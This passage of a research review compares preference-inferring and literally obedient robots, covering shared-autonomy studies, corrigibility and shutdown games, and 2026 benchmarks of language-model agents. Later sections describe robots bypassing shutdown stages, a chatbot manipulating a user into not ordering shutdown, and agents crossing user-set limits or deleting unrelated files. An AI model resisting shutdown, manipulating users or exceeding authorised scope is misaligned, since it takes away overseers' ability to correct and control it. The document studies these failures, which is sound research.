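Here α is the person's share of control. At α = 1 the arm does exactly what she commands, which is literal compliance, and at α = 0 it ignores her command and follows its own plan. In an earlier method, published by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa in 2013, α can depend on how close the arm is to the predicted goal or how probable that goal is. Zurek and colleagues set α by situational confidence instead.

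They represent each intent θ by a cost function $C_\theta$. For reaching a goal, the cost can be the total distance from the goal along the path, and for pouring it can be a neural network trained on demonstrations. The robot calculates how much more her path will cost than the best possible one, assuming that she finishes as well as she can from where she is now:

$$E_\theta = C_\theta(\text{path so far}) + C_\theta(\text{best way to finish}) - C_\theta(\text{best whole path})$$

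Using the same kind of bell-curve approximation as for pushes, the robot then estimates a separate β for each intent:

$$\hat\beta_\theta = \frac{tk}{2E_\theta}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\hat\beta_{\theta^*}}\right)$$

Here *t* is the number of time steps so far, *k* is the number of dimensions in each action, and θ* is the most likely intent. Dividing the excess cost by *t* matters because even a good operator makes more small errors over a longer movement. (In practice, Zurek and colleagues add a constant λ to $E_\theta$, which keeps the estimate finite when the person's path is perfect.)

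Suppose the robot knows two goals, A and B, and has watched two steps of a seven-jointed arm, so *tk* is 14. The person's movement has an excess cost of 8 for goal A and 14 for goal B. Most earlier methods fix β at 1, which, with other terms equal, would make A e⁶, or about 403, times as probable as B and the robot 99.8% sure of A. But β̂ is 14/16, or 0.875, for A and 0.5 for B. Neither is above 1, so α is 1 and the person keeps full control. If the movement had an excess cost of 1 for goal A, β̂ would be 7 and the person's share of control would fall to 14%.

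Bayes' rule compares only the goals in the robot's model, so goal A gets nearly all the probability even though it explains her movement badly, because B explains it worse.

Zurek and colleagues found the same thing when they moved a simulated arm along the best path to a goal the robot didn't know. The robot's belief in one of its known goals quickly rose to almost 100%, so a rule based on belief would have taken all control from the person. Confidence in every known goal stayed so low that she would have kept it. (The formula they print for the belief-based rule is the wrong way round, giving the person full control when the robot is certain, but their text makes the intended rule clear.)

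### How well handing over control works

Eleven people tested the method. They steered a simulated arm with a keyboard because the pandemic ruled out a laboratory study. Everyone tried an unassisted arm, an arm with standard blending, and an arm that set its share of control by its confidence. Standard blending took more control as the arm approached the goal it predicted. The researchers showed people the path to aim for, then measured how far the arm strayed from it and how many keys they pressed.

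People did three tasks. In the first, they steered the robot to a goal it knew. In the second, they steered it to a goal it didn't know, along a path that passed close to a known goal. In the third, they had to pour out a cup, a skill the robot didn't know, at a place it didn't know either.

When the robot knew the goal, people pressed fewer keys (p < 0.0001) and made smaller errors (p = 0.0013) with the confidence-based robot than with the unassisted arm. The confidence-based robot did about as well as standard blending.

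On the two unknown tasks, people put in less effort (p = 0.0005) and made smaller errors (p = 0.005) with the confidence-based robot than with standard blending, which pulled the arm towards the known goal. The confidence-based robot's results were close to those of the unassisted arm, as they should be for a robot that has handed over control. Standard blending produced economical movements in the pouring task, but apparently because it forced people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

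The unassisted arm is an obedient robot, so this study compares inference with obedience, which most experiments on preference inference don't do. Inference did better than obedience when the person's intent was on the robot's list of possible intents, and at best matched it otherwise.

Handing over control also lets the robot watch the person do the task without interfering. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known intent, the robot asks for demonstrations and learns a new cost function from them. After five demonstrations of each unknown task, people needed less effort than with the unassisted arm. In the pouring task they also moved more efficiently (p = 0.0054), but they didn't reach the new goal more accurately.

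People didn't see getting control back as help. In a survey about the unknown tasks, they rated every arm poorly, including the unassisted one, except the confidence-based robot after it had learned the new task.

The study had only 11 participants, 10 of them men. All were between 20 and 30 years old, and most had a technical background. Steering a simulated arm with keys also differs from steering a real one with a joystick.

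A more basic problem, which Zurek and colleagues acknowledge, is that a very erratic operator can look like someone with a new intent. Under the bell-curve approximation, a person heading for goal A with a β of 1 averages an excess cost of *tk*/2, or 7 in the two-step example. Her excess cost is 8 or more about 31% of the time. The low confidence in that example is therefore only weak evidence that the operator's goal is missing from the robot's list.

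Over a long movement, the estimate settles near her true β, so her share of control settles near 1/β, or near 100% if her β is 1 or less. Someone with a tremor may therefore get hardly any help, although she needs it most, while someone who steers accurately, with a β of 4, gets plenty.

The designer can make the robot more helpful by scaling down the cost functions. Dividing every cost by ten multiplies β̂ by ten, so even a shaky operator gets help. But the movement with an excess cost of 8 for goal A would then give a β̂ of 8.75 and leave the person with only 11% of the control, even if she was heading for a goal the robot didn't know. No scale removes this trade-off, because β̂ depends only on how inefficient a movement looks, whatever the reason for it.

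SARI, a system by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, uses the same fallback as Zurek and colleagues. It learns from repeated interactions and returns control to the person when they try an unfamiliar task, according to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026).

### Newer ways to guess what a person wants

Robots can now consider many more possible intents. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a camera on the robot's arm to identify objects the person might want, so nobody has to list them in advance. Other systems use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can draw on common sense about what people usually do with the objects in a scene.

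A longer list of intents is less likely to omit the right one, but many systems still decide how much to help based on how likely they think each listed intent is. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), which reports experiments with 20 participants, bases the robot's share of control on the entropy of that belief. Entropy is highest when the robot considers every intent equally likely and zero when it is certain of one. In the example with goals A and B, the entropy is about 0.025 bits out of a maximum of 1, so a robot that relied on entropy alone would take almost full control. Zurek and colleagues warn that any rule based only on the robot's belief will fail in this way.

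*Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) combines handing over control with asking. While a person steers a two-armed mobile robot, a vision-language model lists her plausible goals. The system then asks a model several times in parallel which one she intends. If too few answers agree, it stays silent and she keeps steering. If enough agree, it says aloud what it proposes to do and takes over only after she presses a key to confirm. If she refuses, she keeps control until the system's next attempt.

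Casper asks when its confidence is high, unlike Bobu and colleagues' robot, which asks when its confidence is low. Casper's questions are therefore easy to answer, because the user only has to accept or reject a specific proposal. The user's answer also protects against a weakness in the confidence measure, since several calls to the same model can agree on the same wrong answer.

Thirteen people used Casper for three household tasks with several steps each. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when they steered the robot entirely themselves. An older method that guessed the target from how close the robot was to each object succeeded only 40.3% of the time, and another that used Bayesian inference from the robot's movements succeeded 45.0% of the time. Both were given Casper's guesses about which skill to use, so they did worse mainly because they chose the wrong object.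 In one case, the Bayesian method would have poured pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

All 13 participants were able-bodied, so the study doesn't show how well Casper would work for people with disabilities. Casper represents an intent only as a skill and an object, such as "pour" and "pan", so it can't propose a particular path. A person who wants the robot to follow one has to steer it herself.

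Even a robot that correctly guesses what she wants can be bad at doing it. Du and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of confidence. One, *c*, is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the person's apparent intent. The other, *a*, reflects how reliably the robot can carry it out. To estimate *a*, the system generates four possible movements for the same instruction and checks how far apart and how jerky they are. The robot's share of control is

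$$w = \sigma\left(\kappa\,(c\,a - \tau) - \delta\right)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and δ runs from 0 when her command and the robot's point the same way to 1 when they are opposite.

The paper illustrates the rule with κ = 5 and τ = 0.4. Suppose the robot is 95% sure what she wants but its ability score *a* is only 0.2. If her command and its own agree, it takes 26% of the control. If it left out *a* and used only intent, it would take 94%, and 85% even if she steered in exactly the opposite direction.

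Twelve people used a small robot arm to put objects in a bin or stack them. They succeeded in 92% of trials with the full method and 83% when they steered without help. Their success rate was 44% when the robot used only its confidence about their intent, and 10% when it always took half the control. With unfamiliar objects, they succeeded in 83% of trials with the full method, 71% without help and 25% when the robot used only its confidence about their intent.

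Everyone steered unassisted first, so practice may explain some of the gap between 83% and 92%, but it can't explain why people did so much worse when the robot relied on its guess about what they wanted. In both this study and the Casper study, literal compliance worked much better than inference without enough checks, but inference with more checks worked best.

Du and colleagues' system still chooses from a list of five instructions, and its probabilities for those five must add up to 100%. The tests with unfamiliar objects measured whether it could carry out a known instruction in a new situation, not whether it could recognise an instruction missing from the list. If a person wants something that isn't on the list, a low ability score may limit the harm, but the robot could be highly capable of doing the wrong thing. The system also smooths its guesses over time, which cut wrong switches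 between instructions from 3.84% to 1.05% but made it more overconfident.

To take control back, the person has to notice that the robot has misread her. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that she can't see the robot's guess about what she wants, so she may not discover a mistake until the arm has moved well away from where she wanted it to go and needs a large correction. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its guess obvious early. *Assistron* (2026) relies less on guessing because the person's explicit commands steer a ready-made model that turns images and language into robot actions.

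### Asking the person

By asking a question, the robot can learn what it could never learn from a low β, but only if the person understands the question. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot's score improved only when it named the feature that people had neglected.

That gain depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. It assumed that people were focusing mainly on the feature it had named, and gave the new demonstrations much more weight as evidence about that feature. When the researchers removed this weighting, the average change fell from a gain of 0.021 to a loss of 0.017. When they applied the same weighting in the robots that asked without an explanation or only showed what they had learned, the differences between the three robots were no longer significant.

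The question helped mainly because the robot was able to interpret the answer. People who heard the name of a feature usually said they had concentrated on it, and they became less consistent about the others. A robot that assumed they were equally careful about every feature would have drawn the wrong conclusions about those others. The other two robots had no reliable way to tell what people were concentrating on. People who had only watched what the robot had learned often misjudged which feature it was having trouble with.

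The researchers expected that naming the feature would also reduce people's workload, but they found no significant difference. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred to see what the robot had learned, and two preferred no explanation. Some found it easier to correct a path they could see than to respond to a description of what the robot didn't understand.

Before choosing its question, the robot uses a language model to discard features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This avoids pointless questions about a fork or an apple on the table, but the robot may never ask about the apple even when someone has an unusual reason to care about it. The paper suggests that a future version could ask whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting more demonstrations.

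None of this lets the robot name a feature that it lacks. The arm with the cup could only have asked something open-ended, such as "What was wrong with that?", and it would have needed a way to turn her answer into a new feature, as FLEX does with typed corrections. But *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* warns that many disabled people can't use natural language to control a robot, so some of the people who depend most on assistive arms would need a way to answer other than speech or typing.

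## Do wrong models justify literal compliance?

The ways in which preference inference fails suggest an argument for obedience:

1. The robot's model of the person and the world will be wrong.
2. Some errors in that model make inference worse than obedience.
3. The robot can't reliably tell when its model contains such an error.
4. Therefore, the robot should obey by default.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the premises leave out how common the harmful errors are and how much they cost. Suppose the robot's model is harmfully wrong with probability *q*, in which case inference does worse than obedience by ℓ units on average. Otherwise, inference does better by *g*. Inference is then the better policy overall if

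$$(1-q)\,g > q\,\ell$$

If *g* is 1 and ℓ is 4, the robot should infer as long as *q* is below 20%. The premises establish only that *q* and ℓ are above zero, and most of the disagreement is about how large *g*, ℓ and *q* are.

### Would a better model be enough?

The argument's safest premise is that the system's model of people and the world will be wrong. Language models have learned a lot about what people tend to want, but even for them, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

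One objection is that designers can make *q* smaller by building richer models. A wrong model can also be good enough. In the simulated order-giving game, a robot whose model lacked two of the ten features would still have comfortably outperformed an obedient one.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that this can't provide a guarantee. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, models a person and a robot that share a reward only the person knows.) The robot would be sure to respond properly to correction only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can reason about all possible worlds and values, so programmers have to use approximations. These would need to be free of bugs and let the robot learn every important parameter in any future situation where its values might be wrong.

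Carey is right about guarantees, but a coffee machine doesn't need one. A fairly small *q* is enough if the worst mistake is a wasted cup of coffee, but reducing *q* from 10% to 1% may not be enough if the worst mistake is ruinous.

### Would detection be enough?

A robot could also infer what a person wants only when its model seems to fit. The robot arm that handed back control when it didn't recognise a person's goal did roughly this. It could still help with familiar goals, a benefit that constant obedience would have lost. The check for fit doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as it catches most of the serious errors.

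Both the burn-in test and situational confidence can miss serious errors. Carey describes a robot that no test of this kind would catch. In each round, a person can order a good action or a bad one. The robot's software treats them as the same action, and when the robot chooses that action itself, it takes the bad one. During the burn-in period it carries out her orders, and its model explains them perfectly, because in the model she always orders the only available action. The robot passes the test, starts making its own decisions and takes the bad action from then on, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

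This example supports literal compliance only if the robot can carry out an order without first classifying it. If the order must pass through the same faulty software, an obedient robot will take the bad action too, starting in the first round.

### What if the order is a mistake?

The benefit of inference, *g*, depends on how often people give bad orders and how bad those orders are. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. The car should hand over control if its owner tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child accidentally switches on manual driving. A car that follows every command literally would hand over control in both cases.

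A defender of obedience can reply that people learn from their mistakes. The woman who ordered the wrong tin could correct her order once she learned of the swap. But learning only helps when a person can notice the mistake and put it right, so it doesn't help the child in the car.

Allowing exceptions to the default is more promising. The car could refuse manual control unless an adult is in the driver's seat, and a household robot could ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. These rules still require the machine to recognise an adult or an irreversible action, but not to infer what the person wants.

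Milli and colleagues also propose a compromise. In the long term, they want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders. In the meantime, they think it is crucial that robots err on the side of obedience and use methods that tolerate wrong models. This is weaker than recommending literal compliance, because the robot they favour still infers preferences once it has passed the burn-in test. They don't say how anyone would know when that period was over.

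### Obedience needs a model too

In the order-giving game, each order names a primitive action, which the robot can take without making further choices. The obedient robot therefore never has to work out what an order means, so a wrong model of the person can't do any damage.

"Tidy the room" is a different kind of order. It describes a result, and not very precisely, so the robot has to choose among thousands of plans that would count as tidying. If *C(o)* is the set of plans that carry out the order *o*, and the robot chooses by its estimate of her reward, then it picks

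$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in C(o)} \hat{R}(p)$$

For a primitive order, *C(o)* contains only one plan, so the estimate makes no difference. Literal compliance with a broader order rules out the plans outside *C(o)* but doesn't determine which plan in *C(o)* to choose.

Suppose the person's papers are all over the floor. The robot weights each unit of clutter removed at 1 and each minute spent at −0.5. Both weights are correct, but the robot has no feature for whether she can get her papers back.

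| Plan | Clutter removed | Minutes | Robot's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the papers on the desk | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| File them in a drawer | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Throw them away | 10 | 2 | 9 | −21 |

All three plans tidy the room, so the robot throws the papers away. It has complied with the order but made the same kind of error as the robots that lacked a feature and overrode good orders. A robot can also be wrong about how the world works. Even if it cares about getting the papers back, it might put them in the recycling bin because it believes the collection is on Friday when it is tonight.

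The order still offers some protection. A robot that obeys it won't rearrange the kitchen, even if its model predicts that she would be delighted. She can strengthen the protection by giving a more specific order, such as "put the papers in the drawer", which makes *C(o)* smaller. But then she has to give more orders and do more of the thinking, and at the extreme she steers every joint of the robot's arm herself.

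The robot could instead choose the plan in *C(o)* that is easiest to reverse, without estimating her preferences. That would have saved the papers. This seems to be the best reply for a defender of literal compliance. However, the robot still needs to know which changes are reversible, and a plan that is easy to reverse may do very little tidying.

Even "shut down" can need interpretation. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that pulling the plug works for a simple system, but may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, or useless if the system has passed its work to other agents. To obey the order, the system needs a concept of what shutting down involves, though it doesn't need to know a person's values.

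### Orders to shut down

The case for obedience is strongest when a person orders a robot to stop, because that order is her last protection against anything that might be wrong with the robot. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts such correction and doesn't try to prevent it.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot can have a reason to accept an order to stop without being specially programmed to do so. If the robot is unsure what a person wants, her order is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad. Carey showed how a single error in the reward function can remove this reason.

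In his example, a safe action is worth 1 unit to the person and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only she knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has a 90% chance of using the right formula. In the other 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error gives it 2 + 52θ, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. It assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

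A robot with the sign error takes the risky action whatever she orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In Milli and colleagues' terms, her order for the safe action is dominated. The sign error coincides with a θ of 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to her average reward. She can't earn more than 2 in any other case, so her average is negative whatever she does. Her best possible average is −1.05, whereas a fully obedient robot would give her 1.5.

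Carey then adds a stage at which the human can order the robot to shut down, an outcome worth 0 to her, and asks whether any way of giving orders would give her a positive average value.

| Version of the game | What the robot with the sign error does | Her average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to follow a shutdown order | carries on | negative |
| Its code forces it to shut down when she orders it | shuts down | 0.9 |
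| As above, but it can bypass the stage where she can stop it | bypasses that stage | negative |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does a robot without the error | 0 |
| It gets compensation for shutting down, and bypassing costs a little | shuts down | 0.9 |
| It gets compensation for shutting down, and bypassing gains a little | bypasses that stage | negative |

In the first version, her order to shut down has no effect, because no value of θ makes shutting down (worth 0) better than carrying on. The robot treats the order as one of her rare random mistakes.

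In the second version, she averages 0.9 if she always orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. With this strategy, a robot without the error earns her 1, and a robot with the error earns her 0. She could raise her average to 1.45 by letting the robot take the risky action whenever it is good for her. In this game, forcing the robot to obey just the shutdown order recovers nearly all the benefit of full obedience, while leaving it free to infer her preferences the rest of the time.

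But the benefit disappears if the robot can skip the stage where she can stop it. The robot expects her to want it to continue, but it also expects her to sometimes press the button by accident, so it skips that stage.

The compensation in the last two versions comes from utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The robot receives as much for shutting down as it would expect to receive for carrying on, which is meant to remove its reason to resist. In the simple form that Carey tests, the outcome depends on whether bypassing the button would leave the robot slightly worse or slightly better off. It could quite plausibly be better off, because it might find another use for the button's hardware. Carey considers adjusting the compensation until the robot is exactly indifferent, but then its choice is often undefined. If it deferred to the person in every such case, it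 would lose the autonomy its designers wanted.

A sign error is only one example. Carey argues that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause the same problems.

The game favours obedience by assuming that the person always knows the right order. Suppose she instead confuses the safe and risky actions with probability *p*. A fully obedient robot then earns 1.5 − 26*p* on average. If *p* is above about 2% and the inferring robot knows this, it always plays safe unless it has the sign error. With the 10% risk of that error included, it averages −1.5. Inference therefore does better than full obedience if she gets more than about 11.5% of her orders wrong, though at that point she would be better off without either robot.

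Her mistakes matter much less when the order is to shut down. In this game, she loses at most 2 units if the robot stops unnecessarily, but she can lose 50 if it wrongly carries on. This is a good reason to treat shutdown orders differently from other orders, at least where stopping is safe.

Carey's proposal is to make obedience to them depend on one small module that programmers can verify, instead of on the whole reward function and prior. He sets three requirements, which should hold even if much of the remaining system is wrong:

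- the module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command;
- the system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- the system has some small incentive to keep the module.

He thinks it is feasible to describe systems that meet these requirements, but he doesn't construct one. The override seems to be the easiest requirement to meet, since the forced shutdown already provided it, but the robot bypassed it. The other two requirements concern the incentives of the rest of the system, where the errors are.

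### What obedience guarantees

Carey and Everitt show that following a shutdown order isn't enough to protect a person. A chatbot that tries to maximise the time she spends talking to it could shut down whenever she asked, but also manipulate her into not asking. They prove that her expected utility won't be negative if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever she orders it to.
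- **Vigilance:** she orders a shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for her than stopping.
- **Caution:** her expected utility from shutting the system down isn't negative, so the system can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

A system that learns a person's preferences could also shut down at the right times without waiting for an order. Carey and Everitt prove that a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) system will do this under four conditions. The system must know her preferences from its observations, control whether it shuts down, and know everything she knew when she gave her order. She must also never order a shutdown she doesn't need. The first condition isn't met if the robot's model lacks a feature she cares about, and the last isn't met if she is careless with her orders.

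They also prove that, under certain conditions, a system that is unsure of her values can shut down at the right times only if it makes sure she gives good instructions and then follows them. These conditions include the system being cautious, controlling its own shutdown and not simply shutting down every time. So uncertainty can lead a preference-learning system back to obedience, but only if it is uncertain about the right things.

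One of their examples shows what happens when its model of the person is wrong. She prefers one of three actions, and the system can manipulate her before she says which. The system expects the manipulation to shift her answer to the next action on the list, so it plans to shift the answer back. If it is right, this earns slightly more than 2/3 of a unit on average. If she reacts differently, it chooses the wrong action every time and averages −2/3. A system that leaves her alone and does what she asks averages 2/3 in either case. (The paper's text describes the second person as answering accurately, while its figure and the policy it gives imply that her answer shifts the other way. The system's plan fails either way.)

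Carey and Everitt's case for obedience is therefore precise, but it depends on the person as well as the system. They propose an algorithm that enforces all three conditions directly. To use it, a designer must know what counts as vigilance and caution, and both depend on the person's true utility function. They point out that a designer who knew that function could simply build a system to maximise it.

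*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives obedience a higher priority than Milli and colleagues' compromise does. Nayebi's agent has five goals: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a failure to defer. He proves that in a one-round game, this agent's best policy is always to wait for the person's decision, even if she is imperfectly rational.

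Nayebi proves that if an agent learns its goals from data, its probability of failure has an upper limit that grows in proportion to the error. The limit can be loose. For example, with weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and a task reward between −1 and 1, total utility runs from −21 to 13. A maximum error of 0.05 on that scale allows even an agent that plans perfectly to fail up to a third of the time. The errors that caused problems in inferring preferences now cause problems in learning what counts as deference. Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the person guarantees the other. He guarantees benefit only by adding vigilance and caution.

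### How developers handle the choice

People usually give language models high-level requests, so developers have to decide how far a model should interpret them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) asks assistants to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. One risk it describes is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

The document limits what an assistant may do with its inferences. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It must stay within the scope the user has agreed to, even if going further seems best for her. In terms of the earlier formula, the assistant can use its inferences to choose a plan, but the plan must be in *C(o)*.

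OpenAI also asks assistants to be careful within that scope. When a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails, OpenAI recommends that the assistant suggest archiving them instead of deleting them. If an instruction looks like a mistake, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences, which Milli and colleagues' robot can't do.

In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model couldn't work out the right behaviour from a goal such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority. It also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

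Anthropic puts more weight on judgement in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its final authority on how its Claude models should behave. In announcing the document, the company argued that models need to understand the reasons behind the behaviour it wants, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations instead of mechanically following specific rules. Anthropic accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some absolute ones for especially high-stakes behaviour. Like Carey's proposal, this makes a few things non-negotiable and leaves the rest to the system's own reasoning, but Anthropic trains these rules into the model instead of putting them in a separate module.

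### Evidence from language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 measure how often language-model agents do more than a user asked. Wrongly inferred preferences may explain some of these cases, but an agent can also exceed its instructions for other reasons.

*ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 security tasks that they could complete only by crossing a limit the user had set. Depending on the model, agents crossed the limit in an estimated 13% to 66% of attempts. These rates are upper bounds for tasks that could also be completed within the limit. They are evidence that agents sometimes disobey an explicit limit when it conflicts with their goal, which a better model of the user's wishes might not have prevented.

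*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless programming tasks, in 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Some agents deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings the user had never mentioned. When the prompt stated what the user had authorised, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took no unrequested actions in the paired scenarios. When the researchers removed that statement, it took unrequested actions 17.1% of the time. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation, not of misread preferences. The results show that an explicit limit can greatly reduce unrequested actions, though the researchers suspect that agents were matching the wording of the statement instead of working out the limits of the task.

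The software around the model also matters. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this study, agents took unrequested actions substantially more often in products that let them act freely than in one that asks the user before continuing.

The closest evidence on vague orders comes from *OverAct* (2026), which tested seven models on tasks involving private information. The models often looked at more information than the request strictly required, and did so much more often when the request was less specific. This would be expected if a vaguer order leaves more for the model to fill in. The benchmark counts all such access as excess, but some users might have welcomed the extra help. Having the agent review its own choices before acting reduced the excess. Most of the improvement came from making it remove items from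 its list, rather than from asking it to justify each one.
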